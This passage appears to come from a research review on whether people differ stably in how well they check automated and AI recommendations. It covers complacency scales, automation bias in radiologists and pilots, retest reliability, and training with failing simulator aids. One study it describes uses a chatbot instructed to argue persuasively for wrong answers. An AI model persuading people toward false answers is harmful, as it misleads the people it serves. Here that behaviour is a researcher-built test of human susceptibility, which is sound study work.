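The monitoring scale was by far the best predictor of people's answers about monitoring. Its correlation with those answers was −0.38 (the abstract gives −0.42, but that is a regression coefficient), so it accounts for about 14% of the variation. The old scale accounts for less than 1%, though Merritt and colleagues could obtain only 12 of its 16 statements, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

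However, participants in this study only reported how much they would monitor, and did not monitor anything. The correlation may partly reflect a wish to be consistent, since someone who has just agreed that monitoring is a waste of time would look inconsistent if they then said they would monitor a self-driving car constantly. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale against eye movements or delays in noticing failures. They also note that people might monitor more when the stakes are real, which would leave less variation for any questionnaire to predict.

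The most useful finding is probably that the scales are only weakly correlated. The monitoring scale correlated at 0.16 with propensity to trust machines and at 0.14 with the workload scale. A person can like machines, trust them and want them to take over more work, and still think that someone should monitor them.

Propensity to trust machines also matters less as people get to know a system, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021). It may therefore be a better predictor for operators who are new to a system than for those who have used it for years.

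The perfect automation schema, a tendency to see automation as infallible, may affect oversight differently once a person has seen the automation fail. Merritt and colleagues recount earlier research in which people with this belief lost more trust than others after seeing an error. A later study traced the effect to all-or-none beliefs. Such a person could check too little before the first visible error and reject too many recommendations afterwards, so how well they did on a test of oversight would depend on when they took it.

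### Tests against what people actually do

Some researchers have compared questionnaire answers with how people actually monitor automation. In the master's thesis *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, DeVries (2001) examined complacency potential, boredom proneness and cognitive failure (a tendency to everyday slips of attention and memory). DeVries concluded that personality influences who becomes complacent.

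A more recent experiment is less encouraging for trust questionnaires. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, put 30 young men in a driving simulator. In the semi-automated condition, the drivers had to monitor the system and brake if it failed to deal with a hazard. In the fully automated condition, the experimenters told them the system would handle everything. Tang and colleagues measured how much the drivers looked at the instruments, how well they distinguished real hazards from false alarms and how quickly they braked, then calculated how each measure changed between conditions.

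How much the drivers trusted the automation beforehand didn't reliably predict any of the three changes. The largest correlation was 0.34. With only 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The three changes were also almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.14 or less. The drivers who increased their monitoring most were not the ones whose detection improved most or who sped up most. Each condition contained only five real hazards, so luck may explain some of this. But if the pattern holds, there may be no single characteristic that makes someone a good overseer, and a questionnaire may be able to predict who looks at the evidence without predicting who understands it.

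Tang and colleagues found one link between a personal characteristic and behaviour. Drivers who were more trusting of other people braked more slowly in the semi-automated condition, even though they had started out with less trust in the automation. The researchers call this "social complacency". The combination is odd, and with so few participants and so many possible correlations, it could be a fluke.

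### Confidence in one's own ability

Prinzel, at NASA, studied self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a particular task well. He gave 30 people, most of them student pilots, a half-hour vigilance test and a questionnaire about their confidence in doing it, then divided them into a more confident and a less confident half. The two halves had done equally well on the test, so they differed in confidence but not in measured skill.

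A week later, the participants began the same kind of simulator task that Parasuraman and colleagues had used. For some, the automation always corrected 14 of every 16 faults, while for others it alternated between correcting 14 and 9. The confident group was much better at catching the faults that the automation missed. Prinzel's measure averages the share of faults that people caught and the share of normal readings that they left alone, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The confident group scored 0.89 and the less confident group 0.74. If nobody raised a false alarm, these scores would mean that the groups caught 78% and 48% of the missed faults, respectively. The less confident group did worse only when the automation's reliability was constant.

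One plausible explanation is that people who doubt their ability to spot a fault are more willing to leave the job to the machine. When the workload increased, participants could hand the tracking task over to the automation, and 87% of the less confident group did so. Nobody in the confident group did, but they found the work more demanding. Prinzel concludes that the less confident group did better under heavy workload because they handed the task over, although he does not report monitoring scores separately by workload.

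Relying on this result would be unwise until someone repeats it with more people. The difference between the groups was so large relative to the variation within them (F = 248 with 30 participants) that their scores can hardly have overlapped. Very few questionnaires in psychology separate people so cleanly. The separation is especially surprising here because people just above and just below the dividing line would normally have almost the same level of confidence.

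### Personality and thinking style

Many psychologists describe personality with the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sterz and colleagues argue for conscientiousness but do not measure its effect, and the trait could also make an employee less likely to catch a wrong recommendation. A conscientious employee follows procedures, and may be just as faithful to one that requires processing 60 claims an hour with the software's help.

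Tang and colleagues used an older personality questionnaire by Hans Eysenck that measures two of the Big Five traits, extraversion and neuroticism. More neurotic drivers tended to trust other people more, which in turn was associated with less initial trust in the automation. Initial trust didn't reliably predict what the drivers did, so we can't infer much from this about whether neurotic people catch more errors.

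Thinking style has somewhat better support as a predictor. Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Questionnaires measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and, scored in reverse, "Thinking is not my idea of fun". *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites four earlier studies to support its claim that people who score higher rely less on incorrect AI recommendations.

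In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The experimenters had instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer, which could be right or wrong. In three of the experiments, participants also filled in a questionnaire with ten subscales on how easily they are persuaded.

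When the chatbot disagreed with participants, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to switch to its answer for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. After correction for testing ten subscales, the evidence was borderline for changes of answer (p = 0.054) and stronger for changes in confidence (p = 0.009). None of the other nine subscales had a statistically significant effect after the correction.

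This effect is fairly small. A person one standard deviation above the average would give in about 8 percentage points less often than a person one standard deviation below it. The set-up made a larger difference in one of the experiments, where a chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time if they never learned the right answers, and 21% of the time if they saw the right answer after each conversation.

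Jones and colleagues' result also combines good and bad advice, so some participants who gave in were correcting their own mistakes. People with a high need for cognition may have been better at spotting bad arguments or just harder to persuade of anything. The second trait would be much less useful in an overseer.

Thoughtful people do not always make better reviewers. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants judged AI outputs in writing tasks, and some of the outputs contained errors. Participants who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were less accurate. The odds ratio was 0.72, which would take someone from judging 70% of outputs correctly to about 63%. Accuracy covers both missed errors and unnecessary corrections, so the result does not show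 whether open-minded people were too ready to see merit in the AI's output or too ready to see faults in it, and these problems would need different remedies.

### Using AI and catching its errors

It is much easier to record whether people use AI than whether they catch its errors, and the characteristics that appear to matter can differ considerably between the two measures. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56, with a chatbot beneath the answer box. Participants used the chatbot for 47% of the tasks. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI, measured with statements such as "I believe that AI will improve my work", used it more often (β = 0.26, p < 0.001), but need for cognition did not predict use (β = −0.07, p = 0.50).

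This doesn't mean that enthusiasts make poor overseers or that need for cognition is irrelevant. Yu and colleagues counted anyone who typed at least one prompt as having used AI, including people who only wanted to double-check their own answer and people who ignored the reply. Someone who consults a chatbot about everything but checks every answer uses AI far more than someone who consults it once a month and believes whatever it says, yet is a much better overseer. Besides, most operators of decision-support systems don't choose whether to get a recommendation, because it is already on the screen.

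*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured how often participants in an event-planning task asked generative AI for advice and how much they relied on it. Participants who thought more highly of generative AI asked for its advice more often, but their beliefs did not reliably predict how much they relied on the advice they received. People who used generative AI more often in daily life relied on its advice slightly more (r = 0.16) but were no more likely to ask for it. The paper suggests that reliance may depend on how people judge each piece of advice as they read it, which a questionnaire about AI in general would not capture.

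Whether someone catches a wrong recommendation may depend on how readily they defer to advice from any source. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an "AI system" or a "human expert". The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so a doctor who follows bad software may also follow bad advice from people. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, however, Greek teachers deferred more to a harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it. General deference and deference to machines could both play a part, and a questionnaire about automation would measure only the second.

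### Does expertise protect people?

Experts can miss a wrong recommendation, though organisations often assume they will notice what a novice would not. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down. Because they all made the same error, neither a personality test nor a count of flying hours could have predicted which pilots would make it.

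A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail, suggested a larger role for experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

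| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, though they still got more than half of these cases wrong. A hospital could easily overlook this benefit, because if the AI were right 95% of the time, the two groups would differ by less than four percentage points in overall accuracy.

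The very experienced readers may have been more willing to disagree with the AI, or they may just have been better at reading the 12 difficult cases. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the readers had a suggestion for every mammogram, so we don't know how they would have rated those cases without one. The conditions were also unlike those in a clinic. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than real systems are, and no patient depended on the result.

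A newer study, which Sánchez also reviews, includes the missing comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Lack of skill doesn't explain these omission errors, because the same readers found many more of these cancers unaided. Sánchez treats the result as preliminary because the group was small and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors. The study suggests that professional training alone doesn't prevent omission errors, but the published comparison doesn't separate readers by experience, so it can't confirm that long-serving readers are better protected.

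Jones and colleagues measured expertise by asking participants how much they knew about physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed more expertise were more accurate before they talked to the chatbot, but they were no better at resisting it and keeping a right answer.

Confidence in the particular answer did make participants harder to persuade, especially when that answer was right. Jones and colleagues estimate that, among participants who started out right, the chatbot would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among those who started out wrong, the figures were 83% and 77%. An organisation would want this pattern in an overseer, but confidence was a poor guide to who was right. The questions were deliberately tricky, and 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

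## Is willingness to question the system a stable trait?

An organisation that tests applicants for their readiness to question software assumes that those who check its output most during the test will still check most a year later, perhaps with different software. This assumption holds only if people keep their rank order over time, behave consistently across systems and tasks, and still differ after they have had the same experience.

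Willingness to question the system can be a stable trait even if everyone's behaviour changes, as long as their ranking stays the same. Suppose three assessors at the insurer open 50%, 30% and 10% of files, and after the software makes an embarrassing error they open 80%, 60% and 40%. A test that ranked them correctly before the error would still rank them correctly. If all three instead end up opening 60%, their earlier differences probably came from what they had or hadn't seen the software do, and the money spent on the test was wasted.

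Trust often falls sharply after a visible failure, but this is only weak evidence against a stable trait. The trait claim is about how operators rank relative to one another, and that ranking can stay the same while average trust falls.

### Similar answers three months apart

The strongest evidence of stability comes from a questionnaire. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave their Complacency Potential Rating Scale to 139 students twice, three months apart. The two scores correlated at 0.87. At that level, about 84% of the people who scored in the upper half the first time would do so again.

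Only 44 of the students returned the second questionnaire, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.93. Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent with each other. It reports the scale's internal consistency (how closely answers to the different statements agree) as 0.90. But in the factor analysis, the strongest factor accounts for only 19% of the variation in answers, which should limit the internal consistency of 16 statements to about 0.72. The retest figure could still be right, but a second estimate would be useful.

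Even if the 0.87 figure is right, three months of similar answers don't establish a trait. Singh and colleagues treated complacency potential as an attitude formed through experience. Their example is a pilot who skips items on a take-off checklist for years without trouble, and so becomes likely to skip the one that matters. An attitude like that could last three months because nothing happened to change it. Merritt and colleagues describe complacency potential as a general tendency across many situations, but they surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't test whether it lasts. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, complacency potential depends partly on the system, so the same person could have a high potential with one system and a low one with another.

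Psychologists usually treat the general tendency to trust other people as fixed, but Baer, Matta and colleagues (2018) point out that people regularly vary around their usual level on many such tendencies. In *A trait-state model of trust propensity*, van der Werff, Freeney and Lance (2019) followed two groups of people through career transitions and found that their tendency to trust had both a stable part and a part that shifted with the situation. They argue that it is probably less stable during such transitions than at other times. If the same is true of trust in machines, a job interview is a poor time to measure it, because candidates are often going through a career transition.

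### The same people tested twice

Very few studies have measured how the same people respond to advice on two separate occasions. The closest is Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, though the adviser in that study was human. Thirty-nine adults in Basel predicted the result of a two-colour lottery 153 times. Each time, they saw a pie chart with the true odds and a video of an adviser recommending a colour. The adviser knew more than they did but was sometimes trying to mislead them. They repeated the task two weeks later.

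How often people followed the adviser was not very stable between sessions, with a reliability below 0.5. At a reliability of 0.5, about two-thirds of those who followed the adviser more than most in the first session would do so again in the second, compared with half by chance. Accuracy was somewhat more stable, at 0.61. This could mean that skill is more stable than willingness to take advice, but with 39 people the difference could easily be due to chance.

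A low retest figure can mean that people changed or that the test measured them badly. To find out which, Karvelis and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of learning to each person's choices, used it to simulate 39 participants who never changed, and checked how well they could recover each simulated person's settings. Recovery was poor for three of the seven settings, at around 0.5, so the test itself was noisy for those. But recovery was 0.96 for the setting that governs how fast people revise their opinion of the adviser, while the real participants' retest figure for it was below 0.5. If the model is roughly right, people did revise their opinions at different speeds in the two sessions.

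Karvelis and colleagues suspect that passing states such as mood, motivation and energy affected the results, but they didn't measure them. Participants may also have worried about being tricked in the first session and relaxed in the second, when they followed the adviser more often without becoming more accurate. If some people relaxed more than others, their rank order would change. An employer who retested staff on a familiar exercise could have the same problem.

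The study is only indirect evidence about oversight. Its participants were advised by a person who might be lying, rather than by software that is sometimes wrong, and they didn't have to look for contrary evidence because the odds were on the screen. Still, a questionnaire about automation produced much more stable scores than choices about advice did. An employer who cares about behaviour should give more weight to the result for choices.

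### Why a short test can hide a trait

Most experiments on automation bias contain only a handful of wrong recommendations, which makes people look inconsistent even if they aren't. Suppose that the reliability of a single wrong recommendation is 0.10. This means that someone who catches one error is only slightly more likely than other people to catch the next. If half of all errors are caught, the chance would be 55% for a person who caught the previous one and 45% for a person who missed it. The standard formula for combining *n* such trials, each with reliability *r*, is:

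$$\text{reliability of the whole test} = \frac{n \times r}{1 + (n-1) \times r}$$

With 20 trials, this gives 20 × 0.10 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.10), or about 0.69. This is also the correlation we would expect between two such tests if nobody changed between them.

| Wrong recommendations in the test | Reliability of the test | Recommendations needed at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 300 |
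| 20 | 0.69 | 1,000 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 1,800 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 4,050 |

Two tests with six errors each would correlate at only 0.40, even if every participant's readiness to question the system were fixed. A researcher seeing this might well conclude that there was no trait. If an employer ranked staff on the two or three errors in a month's work, the ranking would mostly reflect luck.

The 0.10 figure is only an illustration, and the real one may be higher. In Skitka's 1999 experiment, the spread of students' scores on six wrong directives is roughly what we would expect if each directive had a reliability of 0.25. The six together would then have a reliability of about 0.67, which is quite good for such a short test. But all six came in a single session, so this consistency could reflect a passing state such as tiredness.

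The same limit applies to a larger experiment that Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalyse in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*. Sixty people each completed 12 scenarios in which they inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In some scenarios the aid became less reliable without warning, and participants had to press a button if they thought this had happened.

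Participants differed widely in how readily they pressed the button. Tan and colleagues estimated that when an aid's reliability fell from 75% to 70%, a typical participant had about a 32% chance of having pressed it after about 50 trials. The chance was about 76% for someone one standard deviation readier to press it and about 7% for someone one standard deviation less ready.

Much of this difference was probably in threshold, since readier participants also pressed the button when nothing was wrong. Even if the same aid lost no reliability, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a failure by the hundredth trial, and the readier one about 75%. Tan and colleagues also counted the same scenarios several times, at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials, which may make people look more consistent than they were. The experiment gives good reason to think that people have their own thresholds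 for a given task, but it doesn't show whether they keep those thresholds in other tasks.

### From one task to another

A proper test of consistency across systems would give the same people two systems, each with many wrong recommendations, and check whether those who caught the most errors with one also caught the most with the other. Published studies of this kind are hard to find. The closest evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that the task matters a great deal.

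Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators handle four tasks at once in a simulator. The aviators could hand any task to automation, which was either 70% or 90% reliable. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. Across the 68 trials, they handed over resource management 59 times and target tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times.

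The aviators had first filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation. Those who scored higher reported more trust in this particular automation after using it, but neither kind of trust reliably predicted how much they used it. When their workload was high, they were more likely to follow a prompt to switch the automation on.

With only 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of disposition. Handing over a task also isn't the same as failing to check it. But other studies have found a similar gap between trust and behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. A person's level of trust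 could therefore be stable without their behaviour being stable.

Some personal characteristics predict how people use advice on more than one occasion. In three studies with 793 participants, Schultze et al. (2018) asked people to estimate quantities and then offered them advice. People high in "agency", roughly assertiveness and a drive to get things done, took less advice, apparently because they thought themselves more competent. Their first estimates were indeed more accurate. Their apparent disposition to resist advice may therefore partly be a sensible response to needing it less. If so, it should fade when the same person moves to a task they are bad at.

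By contrast, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* found that age, gender, education and employment sector did not predict how far people relied on AI advice. This result gives employers no support for expecting younger or better-educated staff to be more critical of the software.

### A gene linked to automation bias

Genes don't change with mood or experience, so if they predicted how a person handles wrong advice, at least part of that behaviour would be stable. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) looked for such a link in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*. The DBH gene affects an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine. Both are chemical messengers in the brain involved in working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind.

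The researchers tested the genes of 795 people and picked 100 with opposite variants at two points in the DBH gene, leaving out everyone in between. Fifty had the combination that gives low enzyme activity, and so relatively more dopamine, and 50 had the combination that gives high activity.

Participants then played a military commander. Looking at a map of enemy and friendly units, they had ten seconds to choose which enemy to engage and with which unit. They did this 50 times alone, 50 times with a decision aid that was always right, and 200 times with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Before deciding, they could click a button to see the distances used to calculate the aid's recommendation.

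| Condition | Correct decisions, low enzyme activity | Correct decisions, high enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Aid right 80% of the time: right advice | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Aid right 80% of the time: wrong advice | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The groups were almost identical except when the advice was wrong. The high-activity group then scored about seven points lower than it had without the aid, while the low-activity group did no worse than it had alone. The low-activity group also checked wrong advice more than twice as often, decided faster and reported less trust in the aid.

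This result is weaker evidence for a disposition to check than it looks, because the two groups checked equally rarely when the advice was right. Participants could not know that a recommendation was wrong before clicking the button, unless something on the map had already made them suspicious, so a general habit of checking would have produced more clicks when the advice was right as well. The low-activity group seems to have been better at noticing when something was wrong, which is closer to sensitivity than to willingness. Parasuraman and colleagues also favour an explanation based on working memory, though they had no working-memory scores for these participants.

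The effect is also suspiciously large. Genotype accounted for 48% of the variation in how often people in this sample checked wrong advice. Comparing only opposite genotypes inflates this figure, but common variants of a single gene normally account for a tiny fraction of the variation in any complex behaviour. The groups were similar in age and sex, but the paper doesn't report their ancestry, which can differ between genotype groups and create a false association.

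Single-gene findings from this period have replicated poorly. In 2012 Christopher Chabris and colleagues tried to reproduce published links between 12 genetic variants and general intelligence in three samples totaling nearly 10,000 people. If the links had been real, 10 to 15 of their 32 tests should have been statistically significant, but only one was. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 genes that researchers had often linked to depression, in samples of up to several hundred thousand people, and found that these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes picked at random.

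Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that results for COMT, another gene related to dopamine, were weak and inconsistent. They ask for replication in larger samples before anyone draws conclusions about selecting staff. Until then, the study is better treated as a hint that noticing wrong advice depends on lasting mental abilities than as evidence about this gene.

### What experience does to disposition

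Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed the most widely used account of how disposition and experience combine. Their 2015 review covered 127 studies in 101 papers, according to Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*. They divide trust in automation into three layers, which Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trust in automated vehicles*:

- Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation in general, which may reflect age, gender, culture and personality.
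- Situational trust depends on the moment, including the person's self-confidence, the surroundings and what the system is doing.
- Learned trust comes from what a person knows about a particular system, mostly from using it.

An assessor at the insurer might generally believe that computers are accurate (dispositional), know that this one misreads handwritten forms (learned), and accept a handwritten claim anyway at five o'clock on a Friday because 40 more are waiting (situational). A test at the interview would measure only the general belief.

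Walker and colleagues object that situational and learned trust are hard to separate, because people learn about a system through particular situations. They prefer to distinguish the expectations a person brings to a system from the adjustments the person makes while using it. This distinction suits the trait question better, because we can ask how long the initial expectations last.

Differences in operators' willingness to question a system may not last long, because experience can make them all overconfident. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Matthias Beggiato and others in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control for the first time, on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. However, they forgot limitations they had read about in the manual but never encountered on the road.

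In 2008 Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen tested the shift from disposition to experience more directly. They had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated detector, and asked them the same six questions about trust before and after. The students' answers reflected their disposition before the task and their experience with the detector afterwards. Robert, Dennis and Hung similarly found that in virtual teams, whose members may never meet, members' initial trust in each other depended mainly on their own disposition and on the category of person they took their teammates to be.

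But even after using equally good machines, Merritt and Ilgen's students perceived them differently. These perceptions accounted for 52% of the variation in trust beyond what the machines' actual characteristics explained. Extraversion and the general tendency to trust machines also helped to predict who used the detector. Disposition may therefore still matter after people gain experience, because it affects how they perceive the machine.

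A person's readiness to check could also last because it affects what they see. Suppose two new assessors at the insurer each handle 1,000 claims, of which the software gets 20 wrong. One trusts computers and opens 10% of files, while the other is wary and opens 60%. If both notice 80% of the errors in the files they open, the trusting assessor finds one or two errors and the wary one finds nine or ten. Both now have experience that seems to confirm what they believed on their first day. Their rank order could stay the same for years, and a researcher who tested them twice would find a high correlation. Yet the difference might disappear within a week if someone showed the trusting assessor the errors that got through. Readiness to check can therefore have high retest reliability and still be easy to change, provided that people get information they wouldn't have found for themselves.

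### Trait and state scepticism in auditors

Auditors face a similar problem, since they must decide how far to question the accounts and explanations a company's managers give them. Professional standards require them to be sceptical, and accounting researchers have spent years studying whether scepticism is a trait of the auditor or a response to the situation.

Mark Nelson's 2009 review of this research treats an auditor's traits as only one input to sceptical judgement, alongside knowledge, incentives and the evidence. That judgement may or may not lead to sceptical action. An auditor can doubt a figure and still let it pass because challenging it would upset the client or exceed the budget. Similarly, an overseer can suspect that the software is wrong but not override it because they expect trouble for doing so.

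Kathy Hurtt accepted that scepticism can be either a lasting trait or a temporary state, and in 2010 published a 30-statement questionnaire to measure the trait. It covers six characteristics: a questioning mind, suspension of judgement, search for knowledge, interpersonal understanding, autonomy and self-esteem. Scores were reasonably stable when auditors took it again. In an experiment that Hurtt ran with Martha Eining and David Plumlee, auditors with higher scores noticed more contradictions in a set of audit papers and thought of more alternative explanations. The experiment goes further than most research on automation questionnaires because it links a trait score to errors that professionals found. Shani Robinson, Mary Curtis and Jesse Robertson later developed a separate measure of the state, meaning how sceptical an auditor is during a particular task.

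Researchers still disagree about which trait matters. Hurtt's questionnaire measures neutral scepticism, which means withholding judgement until the evidence is in. Others think auditors should start from presumptive doubt, assuming some dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise. Luc Quadackers, Tom Groot and Arnold Wright compared the two in a 2014 study of 96 auditors from a large Dutch firm. They measured presumptive doubt with a questionnaire on trust in other people, scored in reverse. This measure predicted sceptical judgements and decisions better than Hurtt's did, especially when the client was risky.

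That result favours distrust only if more scepticism is better. In signal-detection terms, an auditor who presumes dishonesty has a lower threshold for challenging accounts, and so will tend to challenge more honest ones as well as more false ones. Presuming the worst is also easier to justify with managers, who may have reasons to deceive, than with software, whose errors are not deliberate. An organisation that borrows from auditing would probably do better to look for Hurtt's neutral sceptics, who seek more evidence before they decide.

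## Does practising with a system that fails teach people to check?

If an assessor at the insurer rarely opens files because they have never come across an error, a trainer can have them practise with software that sometimes gives wrong advice. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin tested this idea in a series of experiments that recorded what each trainee looked at before accepting a recommendation.

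### The life-support simulator

Participants looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within a safe range. The system normally runs by itself, but occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. If the participant orders the wrong repair, the fault remains.

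Participants could confirm or refute most diagnoses from tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, and disappeared after ten seconds. The researchers scored verification as the share of necessary readings that a participant opened before ordering the repair. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so checking competed with other work.

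In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people on this task. They warned every participant that the aid could fail, and half also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked more than those who had only been warned, though still less than the task required. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of participants followed it (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). That is only five people, too few to show whether the practice prevented this error.

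### People learned which function fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey made the aid fail in a different way in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, also published in 2008. Their 23 engineering students first spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, the students practised with the aid on ten faults, after being warned that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. For the others, it raised alarms for all ten. In both groups, the aid's diagnoses were always right during training.

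The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning plus missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

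The 80% and 18% correspond to 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, which leaves two students uncounted. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even in such small groups, but its true size is very uncertain.

By the second missed alarm, the gap had nearly disappeared. The students who had only been warned apparently learned about as much from one real failure during the test as the others had from two in training. They had a good chance of learning from it because an overlooked fault in the simulator pushes the readings further and further out of range. But an assessor who accepts a wrong recommendation to pay a claim may never find out. Practice therefore seems most valuable where the first failure could be disastrous, or where people wouldn't discover failures on their own.

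Experiencing missed alarms did not improve how students handled diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis, about 74% of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group. The students who had experienced missed alarms had learned that the alarm could fail, but they had not become more inclined to question the aid in general.

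A 2006 report on training with wrong diagnoses had described the same pattern in reverse. Trainees checked diagnoses more but did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was silent.

Bahner and colleagues think it desirable for operators to distinguish between functions in this way, because trust in each function should match its reliability. That is reasonable if the operator has seen enough of each one to judge it. But an aid that gave a wrong diagnosis one time in ten would still have about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right, so the students had little reason to rule out wrong diagnoses, especially after the experimenter had warned them. They seem to have given their own short experience more weight than the warning.

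Jürgen Sauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2016 with a longer delay. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a process-control simulator. The automation was fully reliable for some people, sometimes missed faults for others, and sometimes misdiagnosed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those who had practised with automation that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis.

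However, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported in 1996 that distrust of one function spread to others in the same system. A trainer can't count on this, though, and would do better to include failures of every function. At the insurer, that would mean practising with both frauds that the software misses and honest claims that it flags. This is much harder for software that can be wrong in ways nobody has anticipated, such as a chatbot that answers open-ended questions.

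The missed-alarm experiment also bears on whether readiness to check is a general trait. Over the first nine faults, when every diagnosis was right, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the necessary readings, while those who later followed it opened 49%. But students who verified diagnoses poorly were no less watchful while the aid was silent, and those who made an error of commission were no more likely to make one of omission. We would expect both links if the students differed in a general habit of questioning, although 23 people is a weak test.

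### The first failure and the second

Operators often handle a system's first failure much worse than later ones, a pattern known as the first-failure effect. In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students who worked without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault was not especially hard to identify.

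Of the 18 students who followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the error. But they spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Training that only made people open more readings would not have helped these 11.

The researchers then tested whether meeting one failure protects people against the next. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, first reported the results in 2010, and the 2012 paper presents the same data as its second experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence. All 88 students had heard that the aid was not perfect. For half of them, it gave a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final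 diagnosis:

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure seems to have cut the error rate by about three-quarters. However, if one student in each half had decided differently, making the totals eight and three, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

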